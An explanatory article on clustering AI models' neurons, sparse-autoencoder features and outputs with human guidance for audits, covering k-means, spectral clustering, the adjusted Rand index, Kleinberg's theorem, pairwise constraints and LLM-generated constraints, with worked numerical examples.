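# Clustering AI models' internals and behaviours with human guidance for audits

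## What is grouped, and what a person can contribute

Clustering sorts items into groups by similarity, without a list of correct answers. People who examine AI models apply it to the parts inside a model and to the text or images the model produces. In human-guided clustering, a person also changes the groups or their meaning, for example by stating that two items belong together or by naming a finished group. Here, that person is an auditor, who examines a model in a structured way to find out what it does, why, and whether it has faults that its developers did not report or know of.

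Auditors group things mainly because there are too many to read individually. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) broke down the activity of Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic language model, into 33,554,432 components. About 65% of these were never active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words). Reading the remaining 12 million or so at one minute each would take one person about a century of working time.

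The purpose of the grouping matters as well as the quantity. Guyon, von Luxburg and Williamson (2009), in *Clustering*, distinguish two uses. In preprocessing, an engineer clusters data to help a later step, such as compressing a sales database before building a recommender system, and judges the clusters by how well the whole system works. In exploratory analysis, a person looks through the groups for things that are new, that someone already suspects, or that everyone hopes are absent. Auditing is exploratory. Guyon and colleagues point out that exploratory use is statistically more demanding. A recommender system can work well even if the clusters differ every time, but a person has limited hours and cannot draw a sound hypothesis from groups that merely fit noise.

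### Neurons, features and outputs

A neuron is a computing unit inside a network that produces a number, called its activation, for each input. An auditor can describe a neuron by listing its activations on a few thousand texts. Neurons with similar lists are candidates for the same group.

Many neurons, however, are polysemantic, which means they have no single meaning. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes one neuron that activates on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons, so that each neuron carries parts of several concepts. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), polysemantic neurons can be in the same layer as neurons with one clear meaning,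 possibly because the network keeps separate neurons for its most frequent or important concepts. Anyone who sorts neurons into groups will therefore find some that fit several groups equally well.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to undo this mixing. Its encoder takes the model's activations, a list of numbers x, and turns them into a much longer list f₁, f₂, f₃ and so on, in which most entries are zero. Its decoder multiplies each nonzero entry by a fixed direction Wᵢ and adds up the results to get x̂, a reconstruction of x. Training minimises

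‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ(x) ‖Wᵢ‖

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term penalizes activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the SAE could simply copy its input. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) explains that training with the penalty pushes the SAE to use its many units for the various patterns that arise in the activations. A higher λ leaves fewer entries active but makes the reconstruction worse.

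A feature is one dimension of that longer list. Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. In each SAE, fewer than 300 features were active on an average token. One feature in the largest SAE becomes active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge and on pictures of it, although the SAE's training data held only text. Researchers choose how many features an SAE has, and this affects which concepts get a feature, since rarer concepts seem to need a larger SAE. The reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% may lie outside the features. Templeton and colleagues call their set of features incomplete and say they have no rigorous test of whether the features capture the model's computations faithfully, and these limits carry over to any groups an auditor makes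 from the features.

Outputs are the answers, whole conversations, images or classifier categories that a model produces. A computer needs numbers to compare texts or images, so each one is represented by an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar items close together. Items can be similar in subject, tone, language or length, and the embedding determines how much each of these counts before clustering starts.

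### Three algorithms and four answers

The same clustering algorithms work on neurons, features and outputs once they are lists of numbers. In an invented example, a model receives two questions about medicines and two about computer passwords, and in each pair it refuses one question and complies with the other. Each response gets a topic number, which is 0 for medicines and 6 for passwords, and a behaviour number, which is 0 for a refusal and 2 for compliance.

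| Answer | Topic | Behaviour | Point |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | medicines | refusal | (0, 0) |
| B | medicines | compliance | (0, 2) |
| C | passwords | refusal | (6, 0) |
| D | passwords | compliance | (6, 2) |

The most common algorithm is k-means. The user first fixes the number of groups, K. The rest, as Bair (2013), in *Semi-supervised clustering methods*, sets it out, goes as follows:

1. Put each item into a group at random.
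2. Compute the mean of each group.
3. Move each item to the group whose mean is nearest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no item moves.

K-means lowers the total squared distance between the items and the means of their groups. With K = 2, the grouping by topic, {A,B},{C,D}, has the lowest total, 4, because every answer lies 1 unit from its group's mean. The grouping {A,C},{B,D} has a total of 36, because every answer lies 3 units away. But k-means can stop at this worse grouping if it starts there at random, because every answer is already closest to its own group's mean, (3,0) or (3,2). Bair therefore advises running k-means several times from different starts and keeping the result with the lowest total.

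Hierarchical clustering builds a tree, usually by starting with every item alone, merging the two most similar clusters, and repeating until one cluster holds everything. The user chooses how to measure the distance between clusters. Single linkage uses the closest pair of members, complete linkage uses the farthest pair, and average linkage uses the mean over all pairs. On the four answers, A joins B and C joins D at a distance of 2, and the two pairs merge at 6 under single linkage or about 6.3 under complete linkage. The user gets separate groups by cutting the tree at some height, and any cut between 2 and 6 groups these answers by topic.

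Spectral clustering works on the links between items. Von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, gives these steps for the simplest version:

1. Build a similarity graph, in which the link between items i and j has a weight wᵢⱼ that is high when they are similar.
2. Form the Laplacian matrix L = D − W, where W holds the weights and D holds each item's total weight on its diagonal.
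3. Compute the k eigenvectors of L with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector f assigns one number to every item.
4. Use those k numbers as the item's new coordinates, and run k-means on them.

Spectral clustering works because f′Lf = ½ Σ wᵢⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ)². When an eigenvector has a small eigenvalue, this sum is small, so strongly linked items must have nearly equal numbers. Unlike k-means on the original coordinates, spectral clustering can separate groups that no straight boundary divides.

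For the four answers, the weight of each link is exp(−distance²/18). This gives 0.80 for answers on the same topic, 0.14 for answers with the same behaviour, and 0.11 for answers that share neither. The smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives all four answers the same number. The second is 0.49, and its eigenvector gives A and B one value and C and D the opposite value, so k-means in step 4 groups the answers by topic. The third is 1.82, and its eigenvector separates A and C from B and D, which is the grouping by refusal. The algorithm misses this grouping when k is 2 because it uses only the first two eigenvectors.

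### Why the data do not settle the grouping

All three algorithms return the topics because 6 is larger than 2, and those numbers were arbitrary. If the auditor had written 10 for compliance, the topic grouping would have a total of 100, the refusal grouping would still have 36, and the best k-means solution would be the refusal grouping. If the value were 6, the points would form a square and the two groupings would tie. The answers are the same in every case. Both groupings are valid, because an auditor who wants to know which subjects users bring to the model needs {A,B},{C,D}, and one who wants to know what the model refuses needs {A,C},{B,D}.

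Much the same is true of real text. Dasgupta and Ng (2014), in *Which Clustering Do You Want?*, discuss film reviews, which one could sort by plot or by the reviewer's verdict. A review may be almost entirely about the plot, with the verdict in one line at the end, so an algorithm that compares word counts will probably sort by plot. Verdicts are also hard to detect because a single review often mixes praise and complaint. Dasgupta and Ng conclude that, without information about the user's intention, an algorithm will sort by whichever dimension is most prominent.

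The adjusted Rand index (ARI) measures how far two groupings agree. It works by pairs of items. Four answers make N = 6 pairs, and Chacón and Rastrojo (2020), in *Minimum adjusted Rand index for two clusterings of a given size*, sort such pairs into four counts:

- a, together in both groupings: none, so a = 0
- b, together by topic only: AB and CD, so b = 2
- c, together by behaviour only: AC and BD, so c = 2
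- d, apart in both: AD and BC, so d = 2

The plain Rand index is the share of pairs on which the groupings agree, (a + d)/N = 2/6 = 1/3. Some agreement arises by chance, and the ARI subtracts it. There are three ways to split four answers into two pairs. Compared with the topic grouping, they have Rand indices of 1, 1/3 and 1/3, which average 5/9. Hence

ARI = (1/3 − 5/9) / (1 − 5/9) = −0.5

The general formula gives the same result:

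ARI = [N(a+d) − {(a+b)(a+c) + (c+d)(b+d)}] / [N² − {(a+b)(a+c) + (c+d)(b+d)}] = (12 − 20)/(36 − 20) = −0.5

An adjusted Rand index (ARI) of 1 means two groupings are identical, and 0 means they agree as much as expected by chance. Chacón and Rastrojo prove that the lowest possible value is −0.5. Two valid groupings of the same four answers can score −0.5, the greatest disagreement the index allows.

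An ARI measures how well two groupings agree, and it measures quality only when the reference grouping is the one the auditor wants. In scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, the two inputs to *adjusted_rand_score* are named "labels_true" and "labels_pred". Someone who enters the topics as the true labels will find that the grouping by refusal scores worse than chance. Guyon and colleagues call it dangerous to judge clusterings against existing class labels, because the data may support a reasonable grouping that the labels do not reflect.

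### Kleinberg's impossibility theorem

There is also a mathematical limit on clustering methods, and people often cite it for more than it proves. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, considered methods that take a table of distances between items and return one flat grouping, meaning a single set of groups with no groups inside them. He showed that no such method can have all three of these properties:

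- Scale invariance: multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged.
- Richness: for every possible grouping, some table of distances makes the method return it.
- Consistency: if items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart, the groups stay as they were.

To see why the three properties conflict, suppose a method had all of them. By richness, there is a table P for which it puts everything into one group, and a table Q for which it puts each item in its own group. Dividing all the distances in Q by a large enough number makes each one smaller than the matching distance in P. By scale invariance, the method still puts each item in its own group for this shrunken table. But moving members of the single group in P closer together can produce the same table, so by consistency the method must also put everything into one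 group, which is a contradiction.

Clustering can still be useful under the theorem, and some groupings can still be better than others. A method need only give up one of the properties, and the loss may be harmless. For example, k-means with K fixed at 2 lacks richness because it never returns three groups, but this doesn't matter to an auditor who wants two. The theorem takes the distances as given, so it doesn't explain the dispute between grouping by topic and grouping by refusal. The auditor settles that dispute earlier, when deciding what the distances measure.

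Consistency is the most contested of the three properties. Suppose a method puts A, B, C and D into one group, and then A moves very close to B and C very close to D. Most people would now see two groups, but a consistent method must still return one. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance*, observe that a tree can keep the large group and show the two small ones inside it. They restate the three properties for trees, add the requirement that the order of the items must not matter, and prove that infinitely many methods satisfy all four. One of these is a version of single linkage that can merge more than two clusters at once, but the corresponding versions of complete and average linkage fail. The methods that pass all recover clusters that are sufficiently well separated, but they can otherwise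 produce very different trees, so finer divisions depend on which method the auditor picked.

### Five forms of guidance

The data don't determine how items should be grouped, so a person has to choose, knowingly or by default. People do this in five ways: they constrain pairs of items, label examples, choose a property, group items by hand, or label finished clusters.

Pairwise constraints require the least from a person. A must-link constraint puts two items in the same cluster, and a cannot-link constraint puts them in different ones. Bair describes a version of k-means that assigns each item to the nearest cluster where it breaks no constraint, and fails if there is no such cluster. Other versions allow violations at a penalty, or change the distances so that linked items lie closer together. In the four-answer example, if must-links join A with C and B with D, the only way to form two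 groups is the grouping by refusal. A single must-link between A and C is not enough, because {A,B,C},{D} also satisfies it and has a total squared distance of about 26.7, well below the 36 of the grouping by refusal.

With labelled examples, the person assigns a few items to clusters and the algorithm places the rest. Suppose the auditor labels A as a refusal and B as compliance, and k-means uses these two points as its starting means. C is slightly closer to A than to B (a squared distance of 36 against 40), and D is slightly closer to B, so the first pass gives {A,C},{B,D} and later passes don't change it. If the auditor had instead labelled A and C by topic, the same procedure would have grouped the items by topic. Bair distinguishes constrained k-means, which never moves a labelled item and so can't correct a wrong label, from seeded k-means, which uses the labels only to start and can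 correct a wrong one later.

A person can also choose the property to sort by. In the example, this means deleting the topic number, which leaves A and C at 0 and B and D at 2. Real data seldom have a column to delete, so the person has to indicate the property some other way. In Dasgupta and Ng's method, the algorithm finds several dimensions from successive eigenvectors, and the user chooses one after seeing a short list of typical words for each. The user does this once and doesn't have to read any documents.

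A person contributes most in manual grouping, where they read the items and build the groups themselves, as researchers do with the features in an attribution graph, a diagram of what contributed to one output. They contribute less when they merge and split clusters that an algorithm has proposed. This is still slow because, as Dasgupta and Ng note, the user has to read many documents from the clusters before deciding whether they belong together.

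These four forms change which items are grouped together. Naming finished clusters does not, because the person reads some members of each cluster after the algorithm has sorted them and writes down what they seem to share. An auditor can check whether guidance changed the grouping by running the same clustering with and without it and calculating the ARI between the two results. Names alone give an ARI of 1, while the labels on A and B in the example above give −0.5.

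Names still affect what an audit finds. An auditor who reads {A,B} and correctly names it "medicines" may never notice that it holds one refusal and one compliance. Renaming {A,B} and {C,D} cannot put the two refusals in the same group. Names can also lead to later changes in the groups, such as when someone merges two clusters because their names match, or discards a cluster called "miscellaneous" without reading the rest of it.

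## Constraints on pairs: how they work and when they mislead

A must-link or cannot-link constraint records whether an auditor thinks two items belong in the same group. The auditor can decide this before knowing how many groups there are or what to call them. Someone who has read fifty refusals may be sure that two of them are alike and still be unable to list every kind of refusal the model produces. Constraints also carry less information than labels. An auditor can convert labels into constraints, because items with the same label must link and items with different labels cannot, but can't recover the labels from a handful of constraints.

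### Constraints the algorithm never breaks

COP-KMeans treats every constraint as a rule. Wagstaff, Cardie and colleagues (2001), in *Constrained K-Means Clustering with Background Knowledge*, built it from ordinary k-means, and it runs as follows:

1. Choose K starting centres.
2. Take the items one at a time. Put each into the cluster with the nearest centre, unless this breaks a constraint with an item already in place. In that case, try the next nearest centre, and so on.
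3. If an item fits in no cluster, stop without a result.
4. Move each centre to the mean of its cluster, and repeat from step 2 until no item changes cluster.

Constraints also imply further constraints. If two items must link and one of them cannot link with a third, the other cannot link with it either. In the four-answer example, suppose the auditor enters the must-links A–C and B–D (the two refusals, and the two cases of compliance) and the cannot-link A–B. The cannot-links A–D, B–C and C–D follow, so three judgements settle all six pairs. Mistakes spread the same way. If the auditor accidentally enters A–B as a must-link, all four answers have to share one group.

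With the three correct constraints and starting centres at A and D, COP-KMeans puts A in the first cluster. B is closer to A, but the cannot-link constraint forces it into the second cluster. C is closer to D, but the constraints require it to join A. D then joins B. The new centres are (3,0) and (3,2). No assignments change on the next pass, so the final clusters are the grouping by refusal.

Placing items one at a time can also fail when a valid grouping exists. Suppose the only constraints are the cannot-links A–D and B–D, and the starting centres are A and B. A and B go into separate clusters, C joins A, and D can't join either cluster. COP-KMeans then stops, although the grouping by topic satisfies both constraints and has the lowest total squared distance of any grouping into two. Baumann and Hochbaum (2022), in *An algorithm for clustering with confidence-based must-link and cannot-link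 constraints*, note that methods of this kind often fail when there are many constraints, especially cannot-links. Their own algorithm, PCCC, places all the items at once by solving an optimisation problem. It also lets the user mark some constraints as certain and give the others a confidence between 0 and 1.

Wagstaff and colleagues reported better accuracy on six datasets with artificial constraints, and a large improvement on a real task, finding the lanes of a road from the GPS positions of cars. Basu and Davidson (2005), in *Clustering with Constraints*, explain that the road task is hard for plain k-means because lanes are long and thin, while k-means is suited to round clusters. The constraints came from the data, so nobody had to judge the pairs by hand. Positions along one car's continuous trace had to link, and positions too far apart to share a lane could not. An auditor could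 sometimes derive constraints from the data too, for example by must-linking all answers that contain the same stock refusal sentence.

### Constraints with a price

In COP-KMeans, a wrong constraint has the same force as a correct one. PCKMeans, which Sugato Basu, Arindam Banerjee and Raymond Mooney published in 2004, charges a penalty w for each broken constraint instead. It looks for the grouping with the lowest value of

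J = Σ ‖xᵢ − μᵢ‖² + w × (broken must-links) + w × (broken cannot-links)

where μᵢ is the mean of the cluster that holds item xᵢ. At w = 0 this is ordinary k-means. As w grows, PCKMeans gives up more and more compactness to avoid breaking a constraint.

In the four-answer example, grouping by topic is the most compact but breaks both must-links, while grouping by refusal breaks no constraints. A lopsided grouping lies between them.

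| Grouping | Squared distances | J with must-links A–C, B–D | J with cannot-link A–B as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A,B},{C,D} by topic | 4 | 4 + 2w | 4 + 3w |
| {A,C},{B,D} by refusal | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| {B},{A,C,D} | 26.7 | 26.7 + w | 26.7 + w |

With the two must-links, the grouping by refusal has the lowest objective value when w is above 16, because 4 + 2w then exceeds 36. Adding the cannot-link lowers this threshold to 32/3, or about 10.7.

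A program may still miss the grouping with the lowest J. Suppose it starts from the grouping by topic and moves one answer at a time, accepting only moves that lower J. To reach the grouping by refusal, it has to pass through a lopsided grouping. With the two must-links alone, that first move lowers J only if w is above 22.7, so between 16 and 22.7 the program keeps the grouping by topic even though the grouping by refusal has a lower J. Adding the cannot-link reduces the threshold for the first move to about 11.3, and the range of w in which the program misses the better grouping almost disappears.

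The right w depends on the scale of the embedding, because w is in the same units as squared distance. Doubling every coordinate in the example would raise the threshold from 16 to 64. Researchers usually choose w by trying several values on items whose correct groups they know, but an auditor exploring a new model seldom has such items.

A bigger difficulty appears when most items have no constraints. Suppose there are a hundred answers at each of the four points, and the auditor constrains only one from each, with the same two must-links as before. The squared distances now total 400 for the grouping by topic and 3,600 for the grouping by refusal. But moving only the two constrained password answers in with the medicines also satisfies both must-links, and brings the total to just about 471. Adding the cannot-link A–B changes which answers move but raises the total by less than 1. However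 large w is, one of these patched versions of the topic grouping scores better than the grouping by refusal, both in PCKMeans and in a method that never breaks constraints. The patched version satisfies every constraint, yet 398 of the 400 answers are still grouped by topic.

### Learning the distance from the constraints

Metric learning avoids this patching by using the constraints to change how the algorithm measures distance for every item, including unconstrained ones. In the example, multiplying all the topic numbers by s leaves the k-means total for the grouping by topic at 4, because its members differ only in behaviour, and changes the total for the grouping by refusal to 36s². When s is below 1/3, plain k-means has its lowest total at the grouping by refusal, without any constraints. With four hundred answers the totals are 400 and 3,600s², so the threshold is still 1/3.

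The constraints show which axis to shrink. A and C, which must link, differ by 6 in topic and 0 in behaviour, and so do B and D. A and B, which cannot link, differ by 0 in topic and 2 in behaviour. A method that makes must-linked pairs as close as possible while holding cannot-linked pairs at a fixed distance will shrink the topic axis and keep the behaviour axis. Without the cannot-link, the best way to minimise the distance between must-linked pairs would be to shrink both axes to zero, which would make all the answers coincide.

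A real embedding mixes topic and behaviour across hundreds of dimensions, so the method usually learns a matrix M and measures the squared distance between x and y as (x − y)ᵀM(x − y). For an embedding with 768 dimensions, M has 295,296 separate entries. A few hundred constraints leave most of them undetermined, so the method needs further assumptions, such as allowing only one weight per dimension. MPCKMeans, from 2004, combines such a learned distance with penalties like those of PCKMeans.

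Deep constrained clustering goes further and trains a neural network to produce a new embedding. Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Deep Constrained Clustering*, start with an autoencoder, a network that compresses each item into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the item from it. They run k-means on the short lists to get starting centres. Each item i then gets a share qᵢⱼ in every cluster j, proportional to 1/(1 + squared distance to centre j), and its shares add up to 1. The losses for a constrained pair a and b are

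must-link: −log Σⱼ qₐⱼ q_bⱼ

cannot-link: −log(1 − Σⱼ qₐⱼ q_bⱼ)

The sum Σⱼ qₐⱼ q_bⱼ is the probability that items a and b end up in the same cluster if each is assigned to a cluster at random, independently, according to its shares. A must-link loss is low when this probability is close to 1, and a cannot-link loss is low when it is close to 0.

When the four answers are grouped by topic, the centres are at (0,1) and (6,1). A's squared distances from them are 1 and 37, which give it shares of 0.95 and 0.05, and C's shares are the reverse. The probability that A and C land together is 0.095, so the must-link A–C has a loss of 2.35. The cannot-link A–B has the same loss. With the centres at (3,0) and (3,2), as in the grouping by refusal, both losses fall to 0.67. If the network also learns an embedding in which topic makes no difference, they fall to 0.33. Training can therefore reduce the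 losses by moving the centres and by changing the embedding. Changing the embedding also affects unconstrained items.

Here too, must-links alone allow a useless solution, in which the network puts everything in one cluster. Zhang and colleagues counter this by also requiring the network to keep reconstructing its inputs, which it can't do if it represents all items identically. They alternate batches of ordinary data, which sharpen the clusters, with batches of constrained pairs. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 6,000 random pairs out of more than a billion raised accuracy from 88.3% to 96.2%. Accuracy here is the share of items in the right category after the best one-to-one matching of clusters to categories.

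The same network can also learn from weaker statements, such as "item A is more like B than like C". An auditor may find these comparisons easier to make than deciding whether two items belong together. Zhang and colleagues found that the comparisons improved the clustering a little less than must-links and cannot-links did.

### When correct constraints make the grouping worse

Results like these are averages, but an auditor normally has only one set of constraints. In 2006, Ian Davidson, Kiri Wagstaff and Sugato Basu showed that constraints improve the older methods on average, but that a considerable fraction of individual constraint sets make the result worse than using no constraints. All the constraints in their experiments were correct, since they came from the true labels.

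Zhang and colleagues, who include Davidson and Basu, repeated the test. For each of three datasets, they drew 100 sets of 3,600 correct constraints, ran each method with and without them from the same starting point, and counted how often the constraints made the clustering worse.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing photos | News stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| COP-KMeans | 45% | 27% | 73% |
| MPCKMeans | 11% | 37% | 80% |
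| Constrained spectral clustering | 19% | 23% | 28% |
| Deep constrained clustering | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The spectral method ran on a smaller sample of 3,000 items, with 180 constraints, because it doesn't scale. On the news stories, COP-KMeans was less accurate with a random set of true constraints than without any about three times in four. An auditor couldn't detect this by checking accuracy, because that requires the true labels.

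Davidson, Wagstaff and Basu proposed two measurements that need no labels. Informativeness is how much the constraints add to what the algorithm would find on its own. One can estimate it by clustering without the constraints and counting how many the result breaks. If k-means groups the four answers by topic, it breaks A–C, B–D and A–B, so those three constraints are as informative as possible. A must-link between A and B would add nothing, because k-means already puts them together.

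Coherence is the degree to which the constraints agree with each other, given the distances. If a is close to b and c is close to d, a must-link a–c and a cannot-link b–d are incoherent, because they put opposite requirements on two nearly identical pairs. In the example, the must-link A–C and the cannot-link B–C are both correct for an auditor who wants to sort by refusal. But A and B are only 2 apart, and C is more than 6 from B, so under the original distances the must-link pulls C towards the medicines and the cannot-link pushes it away. If the topic axis shrinks to zero, A and C coincide, B is 2 away from both, and the constraints no longer conflict.

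This helps explain the last row of the table. When Zhang and colleagues plotted the autoencoder's embedding, many must-links joined items in different clusters, and many cannot-links joined items in the same cluster. Most of these conflicts disappeared after training with the constraints. COP-KMeans has to satisfy the same constraints in an embedding that contradicts them, so it assigns individual items to different clusters from their neighbours.

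Low coherence is a particular danger in an audit. An auditor usually adds constraints because the default clustering groups items by the wrong property, so the most useful constraints will be informative and will often contradict the existing distances. A method that can't change the distances is likely to struggle with such constraints.

*Expert-driven Trace Clustering with Instance-level Constraints* (De Koninck, Nelissen and colleagues, 2021) compared must-links with cannot-links on event traces, each an ordered record of what happened in one case. One dataset had 5,649 permit applications from five Dutch municipalities, with the municipality as the true group. The other had 2,900 sessions of people reading a newspaper on a tablet, which a marketing expert had divided into reading profiles. The researchers drew constraints at random from these groupings, half must-links and half cannot-links,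 so the expert didn't judge individual pairs.

On the reading sessions, most methods without constraints broke between 50% and 80% of the must-links but only 15% to 30% of the cannot-links. De Koninck and colleagues conclude that collecting must-links is the better use of an expert's time. As they point out, much of the difference comes from the number of clusters. With eight clusters of equal size, random assignment separates seven pairs in eight, so it breaks 87.5% of must-links and 12.5% of cannot-links. Averaged over the four, six and eight clusters in the study, random assignment would break about 82% of must-links and 18% of cannot-links. The advice therefore holds for an auditor who expects many groups. With only two groups, such as refusals and compliance, random assignment breaks half of each type, so must-links lose this advantage.

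Obeying the constraints also did little to improve the grouping of the reading sessions as a whole. De Koninck and colleagues measured agreement with the expert's profiles by the Jaccard index: of the pairs that are together in at least one of the two groupings, the share that are together in both. The best score was 0.22, reached both by a constrained method with the smallest set of constraints and by a method that used none. On the permits, a constrained method scored best, at 0.48. They suspect that the marketing expert's profiles depended on things that the order of events doesn't capture well.

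An auditor can check for this without labels by holding some constraints back. In the example with four hundred answers, a patched grouping satisfies all the constraints the auditor entered. But a held-back must-link between two other refusals, one about medicines and one about passwords, would almost certainly fail, which would show that the grouping as a whole is still by topic.

### Language models as the source of constraints

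Collecting constraints by hand is slow, so researchers have tried LLM judges, which are language models that label, sort or score items in place of a person. Viswanathan, Gashteovski and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Enable Few-Shot Clustering*, used GPT-3.5, a model that is now several generations old. A person wrote a short instruction and gave about four worked examples, and the model did the rest. They tried this at three stages:

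- Before clustering, GPT-3.5 wrote keyphrases for each text, such as phrases describing what a customer wants. The researchers embedded the keyphrases and attached the result to the text's own embedding. This is one way to choose a property in words.
- During clustering, GPT-3.5 judged up to 20,000 pairs, and PCKMeans used the answers as must-links and cannot-links. The researchers tuned w on separate data with known groups.
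- After clustering, the researchers took the 500 items that lay closest to the boundary between two clusters. They asked GPT-3.5 whether each belonged with typical members of its cluster and, if it didn't, whether it belonged in one of the next four.

They tested each stage on three collections of short texts and two collections of names, where the task was to group different names for the same thing. The text scores are accuracies, and the name scores are averages of three F1 scores, which combine precision and recall.

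| Dataset | Plain k-means | Keyphrases before | Constraints during | Corrections after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank queries (77 intents) | 64.0 | 65.3 | 59.6 | 64.1 |
| Assistant queries (150 intents) | 77.7 | 79.4 | 79.6 | 77.8 |
| Tweets (89 topics) | 57.5 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 59.0 |
| Names, OPIEC59k | 76.7 | 80.0 | 78.7 | 78.4 |
| Names, ReVerb45k | 82.7 | 84.2 | 82.5 | 82.5 |

Keyphrases helped on every dataset. Constraints gave both the largest gain, on the tweets, and the largest loss, on the bank queries. Corrections made little difference on most datasets because GPT-3.5 was often wrong about items near cluster boundaries. On the assistant queries, it judged 95.0% of pairs correctly overall, but when it moved an item near a boundary to a new cluster, it was right only 57.0% of the time. Most pairs are easy, so overall accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on the hard pairs that decide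 where a boundary goes. An auditor who wants to check an LLM judge should test it on those hard pairs.

The argument for using a model anyway is that it costs less than human judges. Judging 20,000 pairs for OPIEC59k cost about $41 in June 2023. At $11 an hour and three pairs a minute, $41 would have paid for fewer than 700 human judgements. PCKMeans needed at least 2,500 perfectly correct constraints on that dataset before they helped. Keyphrases, however, cost only $2.24 for the same dataset and gave a better result.

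Zhang and colleagues tested how much errors in the constraints matter by deliberately reversing some of them. With 6,000 correct constraints, their method reached 95.0% accuracy on the news stories. Reversing 5% of the constraints reduced this to 85.6%, and reversing 20% reduced it to 76.3%, almost the same as the 75.2% without constraints. The network mostly ignored the false must-links but obeyed the false cannot-links. On the digits, it obeyed them by moving items to clusters of similar-looking digits, which produced a mixed cluster of 3s, 5s and 8s.

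### A method built for unreliable constraints

*Efficient Group-Penalty k-means for Text Clustering with Noisy LLM-Generated Constraints* (Nie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm built on the assumption that some of the constraints are wrong. It first runs k-means and picks a few clear examples, called anchors, near the centre of each cluster. An LLM compares each anchor with up to twelve nearby texts. A clear match becomes a must-link, and any other answer adds no constraint. For cannot-links, the algorithm builds sets of texts that are far apart, adding a text only if the LLM finds no match for it among those already in the set.

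The algorithm then treats all texts that must-links connect, directly or through other texts, as one group. For a must-link group of m texts, of which n lie in the same cluster (the largest such number), the penalty is

λ × (m − n)/(m − 1)

For a cannot-link set, the penalty is λ times the share of its pairs that lie in the same cluster. Each type of constraint has its own λ. For a set of two texts, both formulas reduce to the PCKMeans penalty, with λ in place of w. For larger sets, the total can never exceed λ, unlike the PCKMeans penalty.

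Suppose the LLM correctly links the texts within each of two sets of ten, then adds one false must-link between the sets, which connects all twenty texts. Penalising each broken implied pair by w would give a penalty of 100w for keeping the sets apart, because each of the ten texts in one set is now linked to all ten in the other. The group penalty is λ × 10/19, or about 0.53λ, so a single mistake has limited effect. The cap also weakens correct groups, since the penalty for leaving one text out of a correct group of twenty is only λ/19.

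Nie and colleagues prove that false groups can change the objective by at most the sum of their λ values. They also prove that the search, which moves one text at a time and accepts only moves that lower the objective, always ends. Neither result limits how many texts end up in the wrong cluster, and the search can end before it finds the best grouping.

Tests of the method on nine text datasets used a recent model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, as the judge. About 89% of the must-links and 98% of the cannot-links were correct. The cannot-link figure is less impressive than it looks, because in a dataset with 77 categories of equal size, two texts chosen at random belong to different categories about 99% of the time.

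The nine datasets include the bank queries from the 2023 study, which allows a fairly direct comparison. Plain k-means scored 63.8%, about the same as in 2023. The group-penalty method reached 69.3% with the new constraints, whereas GPT-3.5's constraints had lowered the score in the earlier study. A better judge is only part of the explanation, because the effect of the constraints also depends on the algorithm. When Nie and colleagues gave the same constraints to other algorithms, PCCC scored 63.8%, no better than plain k-means, and COP-KMeans scored 56.3%.

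Over all nine datasets, the new method had an average accuracy of 58.8%, compared with 53.1% for plain k-means and 57.2% for LSCK, an earlier method that enforces LLM constraints more strictly. Its average adjusted Rand index was 0.464, compared with 0.420 for k-means and 0.459 for LSCK. The lead over LSCK is small, and LSCK did better on some datasets, but the new method was about 34 times faster and made a quarter as many calls to the LLM. LSCK's groupings broke fewer constraints but were less accurate, so the share of constraints a grouping satisfies is a poor measure of its quality when some constraints are false.

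In a further experiment, Nie and colleagues measured how much perfect constraints improve clustering. They took 385 bank queries, five for each of the 77 intents, and revealed whether the two queries in a pair shared an intent for a growing share of the 73,920 possible pairs. Accuracy rose from 62.7% to 67.2% with 10% of the pairs, to 87.3% with 60% and to 100% with 80%. Random pairs are an inefficient way to give guidance because only 770 of the 73,920 are must-links. At three pairs a minute, a person would need about 41 hours to judge the first 10%, which is surely longer than it would take to sort the 385 short queries into piles.

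Choosing nearby pairs, as the group-penalty method does, finds must-links much faster. These pairs can correct the border between neighbouring clusters, but they never include texts that the embedding places far apart. In the example with four hundred answers, the twelve nearest neighbours of a refusal about medicines are all refusals about medicines. The LLM would never compare it with a refusal about passwords, so no must-link could join the two. An auditor who wants to sort by a property that the embedding barely records has to choose some distant pairs or change the embedding first.

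### Applying constraints to neurons and features

The experiments in this section cluster texts, names, images, event traces and road positions. None of them constrains neurons or SAE features. The results on short texts are most relevant to audits of a model's outputs, where an auditor could use the same programs with little change. The algorithms would also run on lists of activations from a model's internals, just as they run on embeddings, but there are reasons to expect more problems there.

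Must-links are transitive, which causes problems when a neuron is polysemantic. The neuron described earlier activates on academic citations and Korean text, among other things. An auditor might reasonably must-link it with a second neuron that responds to citations and a third that responds to Korean. Together, these constraints imply that the second and third neurons belong in the same cluster. If the auditor also enters a cannot-link between those two, COP-KMeans can't return a result, and PCKMeans has to violate at least one of the three constraints, even though each is reasonable. SAE features should cause fewer of these conflicts, to the extent that each has a single meaning.

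Scale is a problem for features too. Each constraint covers two features, so even 20,000 constraints could cover at most 40,000 of the roughly 12 million active features in Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, or 0.3%. The position of the rest would depend almost entirely on the distances between features. An auditor would therefore need a method that learns a new distance from the constraints, and would need to hold some constraints back to test that distance.

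## People labelling the clusters inside BERT

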